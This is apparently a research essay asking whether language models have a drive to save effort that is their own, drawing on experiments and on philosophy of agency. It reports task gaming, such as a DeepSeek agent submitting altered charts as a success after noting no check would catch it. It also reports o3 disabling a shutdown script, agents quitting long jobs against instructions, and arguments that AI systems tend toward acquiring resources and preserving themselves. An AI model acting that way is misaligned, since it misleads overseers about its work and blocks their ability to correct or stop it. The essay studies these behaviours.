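The task about type errors came from a broader set of experiments on task gaming, which means appearing to complete a task without completing it. Those experiments focused on DeepSeek v4 Pro, a model that does reason before it acts. They showed that its task gaming depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points, which would not be true of a crude habit.

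This finding and the reflex theory are less opposed than they seem. The finding is about gaming and the theory is about quitting, in two very different models. The DeepSeek experimenters also claim only that beliefs about oversight can affect its gaming, not how much of it they explain. In both cases, though, a statement about grading changed what the model did. The simplest account is that both models have learned which kinds of work get credit. A model without written reasoning can apply that lesson as automatically as a reflex, while a model that reasons in writing can apply it more flexibly.

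One of DeepSeek's runs suggests that task gaming may have little to do with saving effort. The agent had to make a program draw charts faster without changing how they looked. It worked for more than a hundred steps, at one point discarding all its changes and starting again. It then accepted a version that met the speed target but altered the charts, and submitted this as a success. In its reasoning, the agent had noted several times that no automatic check would catch the difference. It had also given the time already spent as a reason to decide, which might suggest that effort counted against continuing. But by then it had done a great deal of honest work. Such an outcome occurred in 2 of 77 runs.

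### Shorter reasoning when questions share a prompt

Models also reason less about a question when a second one follows it. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave two small reasoning models mathematics problems, either alone or with something added to the prompt, and measured how much the reasoning about the original problem shrank. The prompts with two questions contained no request for brevity.

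| Addition to the prompt | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| An empty space for a question | 17.3% | 14.6% |
| An instruction to be concise | 23.3% | 24.6% |
| The question "1+1=?" | 43.3% | 49.3% |
| A hard question | 49.3% | 45.9% |

Earlier work on batched problems trained models to share out a limited token budget, but Deng and colleagues conclude that the models they tested do not plan or allocate anything. In their view, a prompt with several questions makes concise continuations more likely. A model that was saving tokens for the second question would hardly need to save any for "1+1=?" and should save far more for a hard question. Qwen3-4B-Thinking saved slightly less for the hard question than for "1+1=?".

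They do not trace this to particular training data, but imitation is a plausible source. Texts that list several problems together, such as worksheets and answer keys, often give each one a short solution. The effect grew with the length of the list, and accuracy gradually fell. With eight questions, the reasoning about the original problem was 67.3% shorter in the first model and 63.0% shorter in the second.

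Deng and colleagues then trained the models on about 8,000 correct, shortened versions of the models' own solutions. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 48.7% fewer tokens on single questions, averaged over five sets of problems, and its accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. The model could therefore have solved most of these problems with about half the reasoning from the start, which one would not expect if it had a strong aversion to effort.

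## The argument that a learned system has no stake in its own reasoning

A model may stop early or avoid tedious work for many reasons, and outsiders can rarely confirm which explanation is right. One philosophical argument holds that a model has no stake in its own reasoning, meaning it has nothing to gain or lose for itself by how much it thinks. If so, a drive to save effort could exist in a model without being the model's own, whatever produced it, and finding the right explanation would matter much less.

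The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A drive to save effort is a system's own only if effort costs the system something.
2. Nothing can cost a system anything unless the system has something that it must maintain or can lose.
3. A trained model maintains nothing and loses nothing by its reasoning, because other people pay for the computation.
4. Therefore, any economy that a model shows serves someone else's interest.

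The supply thesis is about where a drive comes from, whereas this argument is about whom it benefits. A drive that comes from others can still benefit the one who has it. A child may brush her teeth only because her parents taught her to, but brushing still protects her own teeth.

### Need, metabolism and the self

The idea that nothing can be bad for a system that has nothing to lose is much older than language models. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hans Jonas derived it from metabolism. A stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, but an animal must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or die. It needs food and oxygen, and it may fail to get them. Jonas thought that this constant risk gives an organism a concern for its own existence, so that things can be good or bad for it, as they cannot be for a stone.

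In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell makes the components of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes them. A car factory is allopoietic because it produces cars, not itself. Maturana and Varela at first denied that self-production involves any purpose. Varela later took up Jonas's idea and argued, with Andreas Weber, that a self-producing system which can fall apart has a perspective from which things matter.

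Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in 2005 that self-production is not enough to give a system a stake in what happens to it. A system either keeps producing itself or does not, so self-production alone cannot make one condition slightly worse than another. He argued that an organism must also detect when it is getting closer to danger and act to avoid it, an ability he called adaptivity. A bacterium does this when it senses that the sugar around it is getting scarcer and changes direction. This matters for effort because effort also varies by degree. If a system has a stake in saving effort, using 2,000 tokens must be worse for it than using 200, even when it would survive both.

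The philosopher John Haugeland reached a similar view of computers without relying on biology. He complained that they "don't give a damn". According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, his reason was that a computer has no sense of self and so no sense that an experience has diminished or enlarged it. Haugeland was writing about language. He thought that translating a story about an embarrassing event into German requires understanding embarrassment, which in turn requires a self that can feel shame.

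On Haugeland's account, a system's stake is its standing in its own eyes, which a machine could in principle have without a metabolism. His example implied that translating certain stories requires a self that can feel shame, but language models now translate such stories fluently. They may have such a self, but it is much more plausible that good translation does not require one.

### Acquired preferences and inherent values

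In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) applies the biological argument to language models. He defines values as systematic preferences and traces organisms' values to natural selection. Evolution has given animals internal substitutes for selection, which he calls vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

A language model has systematic preferences too, but Heylighen calls them acquired preferences rather than inherent values. The model does not produce its own components. Data centre staff and hardware maintain its energy supply, which plays no part in its decisions. If the power failed, it would stop. He describes models as allotelic, meaning their goals come from others. A model is also inactive between prompts, and its weights do not change while people use it. If a user deleted a conversation in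 which the model had seemed upset, no trace of the upset would remain.

Heylighen is responding to fears that AI will dominate people or suffer, but his distinction also applies to effort. A model that learns to be brief from a length penalty, or from texts in which people took shortcuts, has acquired a preference for brevity but has no need that brevity helps to meet.

The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because Heylighen also describes reinforcement learning as a faster version of the trial and error in evolution. A length penalty can then work much as a bitter taste does, by producing an internal disposition that stands in for an external loss. The remaining difference is that poisoning threatens the animal's own life, whereas a company, not the model, pays the bill for longer outputs.

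Heylighen also says acquired preferences lack the persistence and flexibility of biological values. This claim is about behaviour, so it doesn't follow from a difference in who bears the loss. Ling and colleagues trained a model to be brief on school problems, and it stayed brief when tested without a penalty on competition problems. A preference can therefore outlast the situation that produced it, even if it protects nothing the model needs.

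### Ends that makers impose

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, bases a version of this argument on the difference between natural things and artefacts. Aristotle held that a natural thing contains the source of its own characteristic changes, as an acorn does when it grows into an oak, whereas an artefact does not. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but its purpose as a bed comes from its maker. Fourie treats AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from design, training and deployment, even when the systems modify themselves.

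This supports the view that a model saves effort for ends that are not its own. But Fourie also uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be true for an end to be achieved. A bed must be stable and roughly flat for someone to sleep on it, although wood has no natural tendency to be either. Similarly, a long-running AI system with few resources may have to acquire more, even if nobody gave it that goal. An agent that must finish a long job within a small budget likewise has to avoid waste.

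Fourie adds that some of this behaviour may arise by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. In an AI system, a feature of the training data might combine with a user's request and an infrastructure limit to produce behaviour that nobody intended.

Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals, which a system pursues as means to other ends, rather than expect to remove them like software bugs. He suggests, among other things, shortening the period over which a system plans. On this version of the argument, the model has no ends of its own, but its tendency to save effort would still be hard to remove. The argument therefore doesn't support the hope that a system without a stake will be easy to correct.

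### Whether a drive must cost its owner something

People seem to be a counterexample to the premise that a drive is one's own only if one loses something by making an effort. The participants in Kool's experiments who chose the easier deck were surely acting on their own aversion to effort. Yet they were going to stay for an hour whichever deck they chose, and psychologists have not found any fuel that the easier deck saved.

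A defender could say that effort was bad for the people in an experiment because it felt unpleasant. The argument would then be about feelings, and who pays for a model's computation would be irrelevant. A better reply is that avoiding effort usually protects something people need, even if it protects nothing in a particular experiment. Heylighen's vicarious selectors work this way. An animal can spit out a bitter berry that is safe to eat, and the reaction is still the animal's own because its function is to protect the animal. On this reading, avoiding effort need not protect the system every time, but the drive must depend on a need that the system really has.

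A functional account rejects even this requirement. It identifies a motive by the role it plays in behaviour, whether or not the system needs or feels anything. *The Missing Drive* (2026) takes this approach to creativity. The psychologist Teresa Amabile held that creative work requires knowledge of a field, creative ways of thinking and intrinsic motivation. The paper proposes five mechanisms that could play the role of intrinsic motivation in a language model:

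- a persona or instruction in the prompt, for creative intent
- a structured method of working, for persistence
- discussion among several models, for social motivation
- a training objective that rewards creativity, for intrinsic reward
- freedom from the pressure of training on human feedback, which the paper likens to the external pressure that suppresses creativity in people.

It reports experimental evidence for three of the five. But people supply the persona, the method, the discussion and the objective, so the account shows how a model could have something that works like motivation but leaves open whether the motivation is the model's own.

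In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for such a functional state experimentally. They asked five models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. Programming tasks tended to get high ratings, while repetitive or exhaustive ones, such as counting from one to a billion, got lower ratings. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when models were asked for the same rating twice.

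The ratings also predicted behaviour. In separate sessions, each model had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. Higher ratings before a task also went with better performance (correlation 0.33) and more apparent effort (0.31), both as judged by another language model. The correlation with answer length was weaker, at 0.18.

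A sentence at the start of the prompt could change these results. Telling a model that its effort would make no real difference lowered its rating and made its answer shorter and worse. Promising it $1,000 raised its rating and made it more likely to choose the task, but sentences meant to motivate the model did not consistently improve its performance.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation, but don't claim that the models feel it. Their results make it less likely that a model's reports about its motivation are random. But no model received the $1,000 or had any use for it. A model that has learned how people write about money, boredom and pointless work could make much the same reports and choices, and the two would be connected because both draw on the same human texts.

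Defenders of the no-stake argument reply that a system can have something that functions as a motive without having a motive. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, describe AI as at best a functional mimic. In their main example, only one of two machines can stay plugged in, either an AI that begs for its existence or the incubator of a premature baby who cannot speak. They argue that the baby is a subject because it is a living body that maintains itself, while the AI only produces the words of a subject.

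Their argument depends on biological idealism, the theory that experience is a fundamental part of reality and that individual subjects appear in it as living, self-producing bodies. They acknowledge that observations alone cannot settle which theory of this kind is true. A reader who rejects biological idealism has little reason to accept their claim that only living things can be subjects. Whether a system is a conscious subject is also a separate question from whether it has a lasting disposition to save effort.

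Much of the disagreement comes from the word "own". In one sense, a drive is a system's own if it operates within the system and guides what it does across many situations. A model could have such a drive even if wasted effort did it no harm. In a more demanding sense, the drive must also serve some need of the system, which makes the premise that such a drive requires a stake close to true by definition. The no-stake argument works only with the more demanding sense.

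### A reason to save that comes from a goal

A system without a metabolism may still have something to lose. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, whatever their design. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, explains that a system makes more progress towards almost any goal by running efficiently and continuing to run, so it has a reason to do both even if nobody programmed it to.

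An invented example shows how a reason to save effort can arise this way. An agent has 100 steps to check a spreadsheet and repair a program. Each task is worth 1 point if it succeeds, and unused steps are worth nothing. The agent's chance of success on each task depends on how many steps it uses.

| Steps on spreadsheet | Steps on program | Spreadsheet succeeds | Program succeeds | Expected points |
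|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 80 | 60% | 85% | 1.45 |
| 40 | 60 | 80% | 70% | 1.50 |
| 60 | 40 | 90% | 40% | 1.30 |
| 80 | 20 | 95% | 10% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 97% | 0% | 0.97 |

Among these options, the agent scores highest if it stops checking the spreadsheet after 40 steps. Twenty more steps would add 0.10 points there but lose 0.30 on the program. Someone who saw only the spreadsheet might call the agent lazy. The reward contains no length penalty, but the agent can't use a step on one task if it has already spent it on the other.

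The agent would also lose 0.20 expected points if a software fault wasted 20 of its steps. Its best option would then be to spend 20 of the remaining 80 steps on the spreadsheet and 60 on the program, for 1.30 expected points. The reason to save steps would disappear if somebody raised the limit to 200, since the agent could then spend 100 on each task and expect 1.87 points. It would also disappear if somebody cancelled the repair, since all 100 steps could then go to the spreadsheet.

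If "can lose" means only that things can go worse by the standard of the system's goal, the agent meets the requirement. Defenders of the argument reply that this reason to save comes from a goal someone else supplied. If the agent's goal were to use as many steps as possible, the same 20 wasted steps would be a success. Whether the waste counts as a loss depends on the goal, and it doesn't seem to be bad for the agent in any other way.

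An animal's needs do not depend on what it is trying to do. If a trainer taught a dog to ignore food, the dog would stop pursuing food but would still need it, and would eventually starve. If developers gave a model a new goal, however, it isn't clear what need could be left over from the old one.

The defenders' best answer is that an organism has needs apart from its current goals, while the agent in the example has only its goals. The outside origin of the agent's goal is not enough alone, because the same argument would then apply to people, who also have goals that evolution and upbringing gave them.

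Heylighen's separate objection to Omohundro's reasoning is that an agent that judged every step by a single goal would have to compare far too many possibilities. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. In his view, language models avoid this problem by selecting continuations that are plausible in context rather than searching for the best way to achieve one fixed goal.

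This is a fair objection to the idea that a model must pursue every useful means to its goal, but it doesn't remove the reason to save effort. An agent can compare six ways of dividing its steps without comparing every possible future. The objection may even strengthen the reason, because an agent that can consider only a few possibilities has room for fewer others each time it examines one.

But a system can have a reason to save effort without acting on it. The small models that Deng and colleagues tested, for example, did not seem to budget their reasoning between questions at all. Omohundro's argument explains why a capable planner would economise, but predicts much less about models that do not plan their effort.

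### What an agent can lose

The premise that a model loses nothing by reasoning is correct about money, since the company pays for the electricity and tokens. But reasoning can still prevent an agent from finishing a task, because the tokens take up space in its context window. Suppose an agent has 50,000 tokens left and needs 40,000 to complete a job. If it uses 15,000 on reasoning that doesn't help, it will run out of space 5,000 tokens too early and fail at its goal.

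Some products reduce this problem by deleting or summarising earlier text. The agent can then continue but may lose information it needs, as happened with the Claude Code bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's reasoning.

Shutdown can also be a loss relative to a goal. If the agent in the budget example has checked the spreadsheet and still has 60 steps left for the program, it loses 0.70 expected points by being switched off then. According to Chin, the organisation Palisade Research tested a similar situation in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly told to. Claude and Gemini models nearly always followed the procedure under the same conditions.

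These results count against Heylighen's description of a model that would simply stop. That description fits a power cut without warning, but an agent that has tools and is warned of a shutdown may act to keep running. The results still do not show that any model values its existence for its own sake. Chin notes that the experiments put models under artificial pressure and that none of the research groups involved claims their models have a stake in continuing to exist. He infers from the differences between developers that the behaviour comes from particular training choices. Palisade suggested that one possible source is training that rewards models for getting the right answer, which may teach them to work around obstacles.

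The no-stake argument is more convincing for a set of weights than for a long-lived agent built on them. When a run ends, that run can no longer finish its task, but the trained model loses nothing, because its weights are unchanged and it can start another run at once. If an agent has kept notes over many months, however, deleting them could destroy skills and unfinished plans that no copy of the weights contains.

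The premise that reasoning costs the system nothing because others pay for it also depends on how people currently run these systems. An agent could instead have to earn money to rent its own server, and stop for good when its account is empty. Every token would then use up money the agent needs to keep running. The premise would be false for this agent, even though it would still not produce its own components and its developers would probably have trained it to keep the account full.

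Heylighen does not limit inherent values to biology in principle, but he thinks that people cannot yet build a self-producing system as complex and sensitive as an organism. A robot body would not be enough, in his view, because it is made of inert material that needs little more than electricity. The rented server would probably not satisfy him either, but that example still shows that the claim about payment does not follow from what a learned system is.

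### What the argument proves

The argument holds only in a fairly narrow form. A current language model has no known need apart from the goals that training, developers and users have given it. If a drive is a system's own only when it serves such a need, then no drive to save effort found so far in these models is their own. Someone who rejects this requirement can accept the rest of the argument and still say that a model has its own drive in the functional sense.

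The original conclusion, that any economy of effort must serve someone else's interest, does not follow even if all the premises are true, because a habit may serve nobody. Lee and colleagues' small model collapsed under a length penalty, which benefited neither the model nor its trainers. Tedium aversion, if real, also seems to run against the developers' interests.

The narrower argument also gives little reason to expect any particular behaviour. A model without a stake can still cut corners, resist instructions to continue and carry a habit of brevity into new tasks. Nor does having a stake guarantee that a system will save effort, since people have a stake and still spend effort on crosswords. Haugeland made the same mistake of inferring behaviour from caring when he assumed that a system that did not care could not translate as people who care do.

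Cantrill similarly argues that LLMs lack laziness because work costs them nothing. His premise is right if only a system with needs of its own can bear a cost. But DeepSeek-V4 has equally little at stake at each of its effort levels, and its developers still trained it to think less at some than at others.

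## Whether a drive instilled by training can be the system's own

A simpler objection is that a model's drive isn't its own because training put it there. On this view, if a length penalty taught a model to stop early, the tendency belongs to whoever wrote the penalty. The objection doesn't depend on any claim about metabolism or needs, but it does assume that a drive from outside can't be one's own. People's aversion to mental effort is an obvious test of that assumption.

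### The parity argument

The parity argument compares drives instilled by training with human drives. People did not choose to find hard thinking unpleasant. They probably inherited some of the aversion, and experience shaped the rest. Yet when a woman puts off her tax return, the reluctance is still hers. An outside origin therefore does not by itself stop a drive from being a person's own, and the same should hold for a machine.

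Curiosity in rats also supports the view that an instilled drive can be a system's own. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe hungry rats that would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats that cross an electrified grid to reach one. They conclude that evolution built in this curiosity. It would be strange to infer from that origin that the curiosity isn't the rat's own.

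A critic could consistently reply that people don't own their drives either, but this gives up the contrast between people and machines that the objection was meant to draw. It also fits badly with how people judge one another. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Peter Strawson argued that we never stop holding people responsible merely because their behaviour had causes. We stop for particular reasons, such as that the person was suffering from an insane delusion. If ownership works similarly, a critic has to name a particular feature of training that makes a drive not the system's own.

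The parity argument removes one objection. It does not show that any machine has a drive of its own.

### How an outer measure produces an inner reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, provide a way to make the comparison with evolution exact. The theory of reinforcement learning explains how an agent can learn to earn more reward, but not where the reward comes from. In animals, evolution supplied it. They therefore defined the best reward function as the one that leads to the greatest success by some outer measure, which they call fitness:

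r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over many environments. The agent learns only from the reward r, not from F.

In one experiment, a simulated agent spent 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions to find the one that produced the highest fitness.

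| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter most. They show a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although the measure of fitness doesn't include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst, but an agent penalised too heavily for it spent too little time eating.

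In another experiment, the agent could find food only by opening boxes, and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open than when it was closed. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and it already knew how when food appeared.

The same three levels appear in people and in language models.

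| Level | Simulated agent | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer measure | Food eaten over a lifetime | Reproductive success | What developers want, such as cheap, correct answers |
| Reward | Numbers for hunger and thirst | Unpleasantness of effort, among others | Correctness minus a length penalty |
| Learned behaviour | A route between food and water | Habits of work | When to stop |

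The formula for r* does not specify who or what chose the outer measure. Singh and his co-authors wrote the measure themselves and had a computer search for the reward, so people took the place of evolution. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) describes a simulation without a central scorer. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, and its age and energy determine whether it dies or has offspring. If both methods happened to produce the same reward function, two otherwise identical agents would learn from it in the same way, and it is hard to see why only one of them should own the resulting drive.

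The parallel is structural, and the agents in the 2009 experiments received no penalty for effort. But it shows how a drive can come entirely from an outer measure and still concern something the measure does not include.

### Designers, retraining and benefit

One real difference between training and evolution that critics can point to is that developers have intentions and natural selection has none. This doesn't by itself show that a trained drive isn't the system's own, because farmers also have intentions when they breed animals. They have bred meat chickens to eat and grow so fast that the growth can harm the birds, and the appetite still belongs to the chickens.

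A designer's intentions are also a poor test of whether a model owns a drive. Suppose one developer adds a length penalty on purpose, another adds the same penalty through a programming error, and the two models have identical weights. If intentions disqualified a drive, only the model with the accidental penalty could own its drive to be brief. A designer's intention is also distinct from the drive it leads to. Baldassarre and colleagues separate a designer's "purpose" from the robot's "desire", the robot's internal representation of that purpose, and they consider matching the two an open problem. Intentions matter more for deciding who deserves blame when a drive does harm.

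A developer can also remove a drive at will by retraining the model. This gives the developer power over the model's future, but it doesn't determine whose drive it is now. If a doctor had a pill that cured reluctance to do paperwork, a patient who had not taken it would still have her own reluctance. But if the developer produced each stop by adjusting the weights before every step, the model would have no lasting disposition to own.

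Organisms gained from their drives and models do not, but this remaining difference does not prevent a model's drive from being its own. Heylighen points out that users' demands are the selective pressure on AI systems, so what survives is whatever is useful to people. This is mostly right about who benefits, but a drive can be an animal's own without benefiting it. Selection favours traits that helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, and those traits need not help the animal that has them now. A person's taste for sugar is still her own when it is ruining her teeth. Someone who thinks that ownership requires a need can still appeal to the no-stake argument, but that argument then depends on the model's lack of a need rather than on the drive's outside origin.

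### Manipulation and history

A drive can be a system's own in at least three senses: origin, if the drive started with the system; causal control, if it controls what the system does now; and endorsement, if the system accepts it on reflection.

The best support for the origin sense comes from stories about manipulation. In 1995 the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two philosophy professors, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to work harder, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she reflects on it, is content to do so. Many readers think that Ann's devotion to work is her own and Beth's is not, even though they now have the same values. If these readers are right,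 whether a value is someone's own depends partly on how she came to have it.

On Mele's account, Beth's values are not her own because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to assess and revise them. Outside influence alone does not explain the difference between her and Ann, since other people influenced Ann too. A critic of the parity argument needs a specific reason of this kind.

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, from 2001, makes it harder to stop there. A man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In successive versions of the story:

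1. neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment
2. they programmed him at the start of his life
3. his family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist
4. he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in one but not the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in any of them. He thinks Plum still wouldn't be responsible if the manipulator were a machine that had formed by chance, which counts against the idea that the manipulators' intentions explain why Plum isn't responsible.

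Pereboom writes about moral responsibility, but a similar argument about ownership would use the parity between training and upbringing to deny that people own their drives. If a drive that came from training is not a model's own, and upbringing is no different in the relevant way, then people don't own their drives either. One can also reverse the argument, as Michael McKenna does for responsibility. If the ordinary man is responsible, and the cases really are alike, then the manipulated man is responsible too. The cases alone don't show which argument to accept. On Mele's account there is no need to choose, because the cases are not alike: an ordinary upbringing need not bypass a person's capacity to assess her values.

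Training does seem to bypass any such capacity in a model. The algorithm adjusts the weights regardless of what the model would output if asked about the change. But brainwashing Beth was wrong partly because she already had values, and a network at the start of training has only random weights. Its first dispositions are more like a child's earliest inclinations than like Beth's new devotion to philosophy. Humans didn't choose their aversion to effort either, since it came from evolution.

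Retraining a finished model more closely resembles the manipulation cases. Suppose developers take a model that works persistently through long jobs and would defend doing so, then train it to stop early. On Mele's account, this new drive might not be the model's own, whereas the same drive could be its own in a model that had never worked any other way. The account applies only if the model can assess its dispositions. So manipulation cases give a reason to distrust only some of the drives that come from training.

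### What an individual learns

The best support for the other side comes from Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Dretske asked when a thing's meaning helps explain its effects. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have meaning, but that meaning plays no part in breaking the glass. The meaning of an internal state in an animal or machine might likewise play no part in the behaviour that the state causes.

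Dretske's answer depends on learning. According to Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, a piece of behaviour counts as an action for Dretske under three conditions:

- An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

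Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at the pellets while exploring, finds them tasty, and becomes disposed to peck whenever it is in that state. This connection between state and action came from the bird's own pecking and the taste of the pellets. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer made that connection.

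A model could acquire a drive to stop early in the same way as the bird. Suppose that, during training, some internal state comes to correlate with having a lot of work left. Under a length penalty, attempts that end early in that state earn more reward, so training strengthens the link between the state and stopping. The developer wrote the penalty, but the link came from the model's own attempts and their results, and the developer may not know it exists. In this sense, the state's role in the model's behaviour is the model's own, although the reward came from someone else.

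The surprising result for the parity argument is that any innate part of human effort aversion fails Dretske's learning condition, while a model's learned aversion could meet it. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin replies that without the learning condition even a thermostat would count as an agent, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Learning also gives a system some independence from what its designer knew. Butlin acknowledges that a full defence of the condition would need more than this.

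One can also dispute whether training is learning in Dretske's sense. Training resembles an individual's learning more than it resembles evolution, because developers usually train one network continuously and change it in response to its own outputs. The comparison with evolution would be better if a model's weights were like genes and each conversation were like a life, and the drive would then be innate. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks.

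Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are still too easy to meet, because AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, satisfies them without pursuing any goal. He adds that the learning process must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and must promote success over a series of outputs. Training a program to play a video game can meet these conditions, since the program can learn to make moves that score nothing now but lead to more points later. Pre-training a language model cannot, because the model's prediction of the next word has no effect on the text it is given next.

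On Butlin's account, then, it matters how a model came to save effort. A model that became brief only by learning to predict terse human writing would not have gained a goal that way. An agent that learned through reinforcement to finish long jobs early could have one, because each of its commands changed what it saw next. Reinforcement training on single answers is harder to classify. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, which is a reason to count this training as the kind that can give a model a goal. But if the whole answer counts as one output, the model makes a choice, gets a reward and starts afresh. Butlin says that systems built for problems of that form are not generally agents.

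A system's history matters on Butlin's view too. If developers trained a second network to imitate the early-stopping agent's transcripts, it might behave identically, but Butlin would not call it an agent. The original would still be an agent after its developers froze its weights, because its behaviour would still come from what it had learned. Unlike Mele, Butlin is concerned with how the system learned, not with whether anyone bypassed its judgement.

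### Accepting or rejecting a drive

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to do something from wanting to have a certain desire. Someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. For example, a student who wants both to watch television and to study may want her desire to study to be the one she acts on.

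Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two drug addicts who have the same physical addiction. One hates it and always struggles against it without success. As Rostbøll recounts, Frankfurt says this man can meaningfully describe what moves him as "a force other than his own". The other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, and Frankfurt calls such a being a wanton. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but has no preference about which desires move it. Frankfurt counts very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons.

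Frankfurt allows that a person can want something without feeling anything about it or even knowing that he wants it. He also thinks it conceptually possible for members of other species to be persons. On his account, the lack of a body or feelings would not automatically exclude a model, but the model would need to have second-order volitions, not just be able to talk about them.

Manipulation also poses a problem for endorsement. Beth approves of her new devotion to work because the brainwashers changed the values by which she judges it. Developers could similarly train a model both to stop early and to approve of stopping early. Its approval would then be little evidence of whether the drive was its own in the origin sense. But people's upbringing also gives them many of the standards they use to judge their desires, so an outside origin does not automatically disqualify a model's approval.

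### An agent that disowns its own behaviour

Suppose a coding agent keeps ending large jobs early, as in Greenblatt's reports, even when its instructions forbid it. When a user asks about this, it replies that it should have continued and does not want to work this way. Suppose also that investigators have traced the habit to a length penalty in its training on long tasks.

| Sense of "own" | Is the drive to stop early the agent's own? |
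|---|---|
| Origin | No. The length penalty explains it. |
| Causal control | Yes. The agent learned it from its own attempts, and it now guides what the agent does. |
| Endorsement | No, if the agent really wants a different drive to move it. If it has no such preference, it neither accepts nor rejects the drive. |

Mele's version of the origin sense is more lenient than the one in the table. Under his version, the drive would be foreign only if the penalty had overridden the agent's capacity to assess dispositions it already had.

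The verdict on endorsement depends on whether the agent's reply expresses a second-order volition. An apology alone is weak evidence of one, because language models have learned from many human apologies. Frankfurt's unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to resist the drug. An agent with a comparable volition might turn on a stop hook that keeps it from quitting, if given the choice, or leave a note telling its next session to carry on. If it apologised every time but never used such an opportunity, it would look more like what Frankfurt calls a wanton, an agent without second-order volitions.

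A person's drive can also be their own in one sense but not in another. A man who procrastinates may have inherited part of his aversion to effort, act on it every evening and wish that he didn't. His friends would still call the procrastination his, and they would understand him if he said it was not what he really wanted, without having to decide which sense of "own" is the only correct one.

Whether a drive is self-initiated depends only on the origin sense of "own", so the coding agent does not have a self-initiated drive. The agent imagined earlier, whose notes gradually built up into a practice of declining long jobs, would have one, though it could still reread those notes and reject the practice.

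## What would count as evidence of a self-initiated drive

If the agent with the notes began declining long jobs, its refusals would look the same as those of an agent that had learned from a length penalty to decline them. Evidence of a self-initiated drive must therefore show both that the agent has a drive to save effort and that no feature of its training supplied that drive. Six tests together address these two points.

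| What to do | Result that favours a drive | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Offer more reward for more work, and vary both | The model gives up reward to save effort, and gives up more when the saving is larger | Indifference to effort, with a habit of breaking ties towards the shorter option |
| Repeat the choice with other tasks, counting reasoning tokens, output tokens and tool steps | The model saves effort in all of them | Dislike of one kind of task |
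| Change the instructions and the character that the model plays | The preference stays about the same | Misread instructions, or the imitation of a bored character |
| Alter the model's internal estimate of how much work an option needs | The choice follows the estimate | A reaction to something else about the option, such as its wording |
| Train a model with no cost on length or time | Effort aversion appears anyway | A length penalty or a limit |
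| Examine the base model and the text it learned from | Neither shows the aversion | Imitation of human writing |

The tests of training and text concern where a drive came from, and the others concern whether there is one.

### Unwilling or unable

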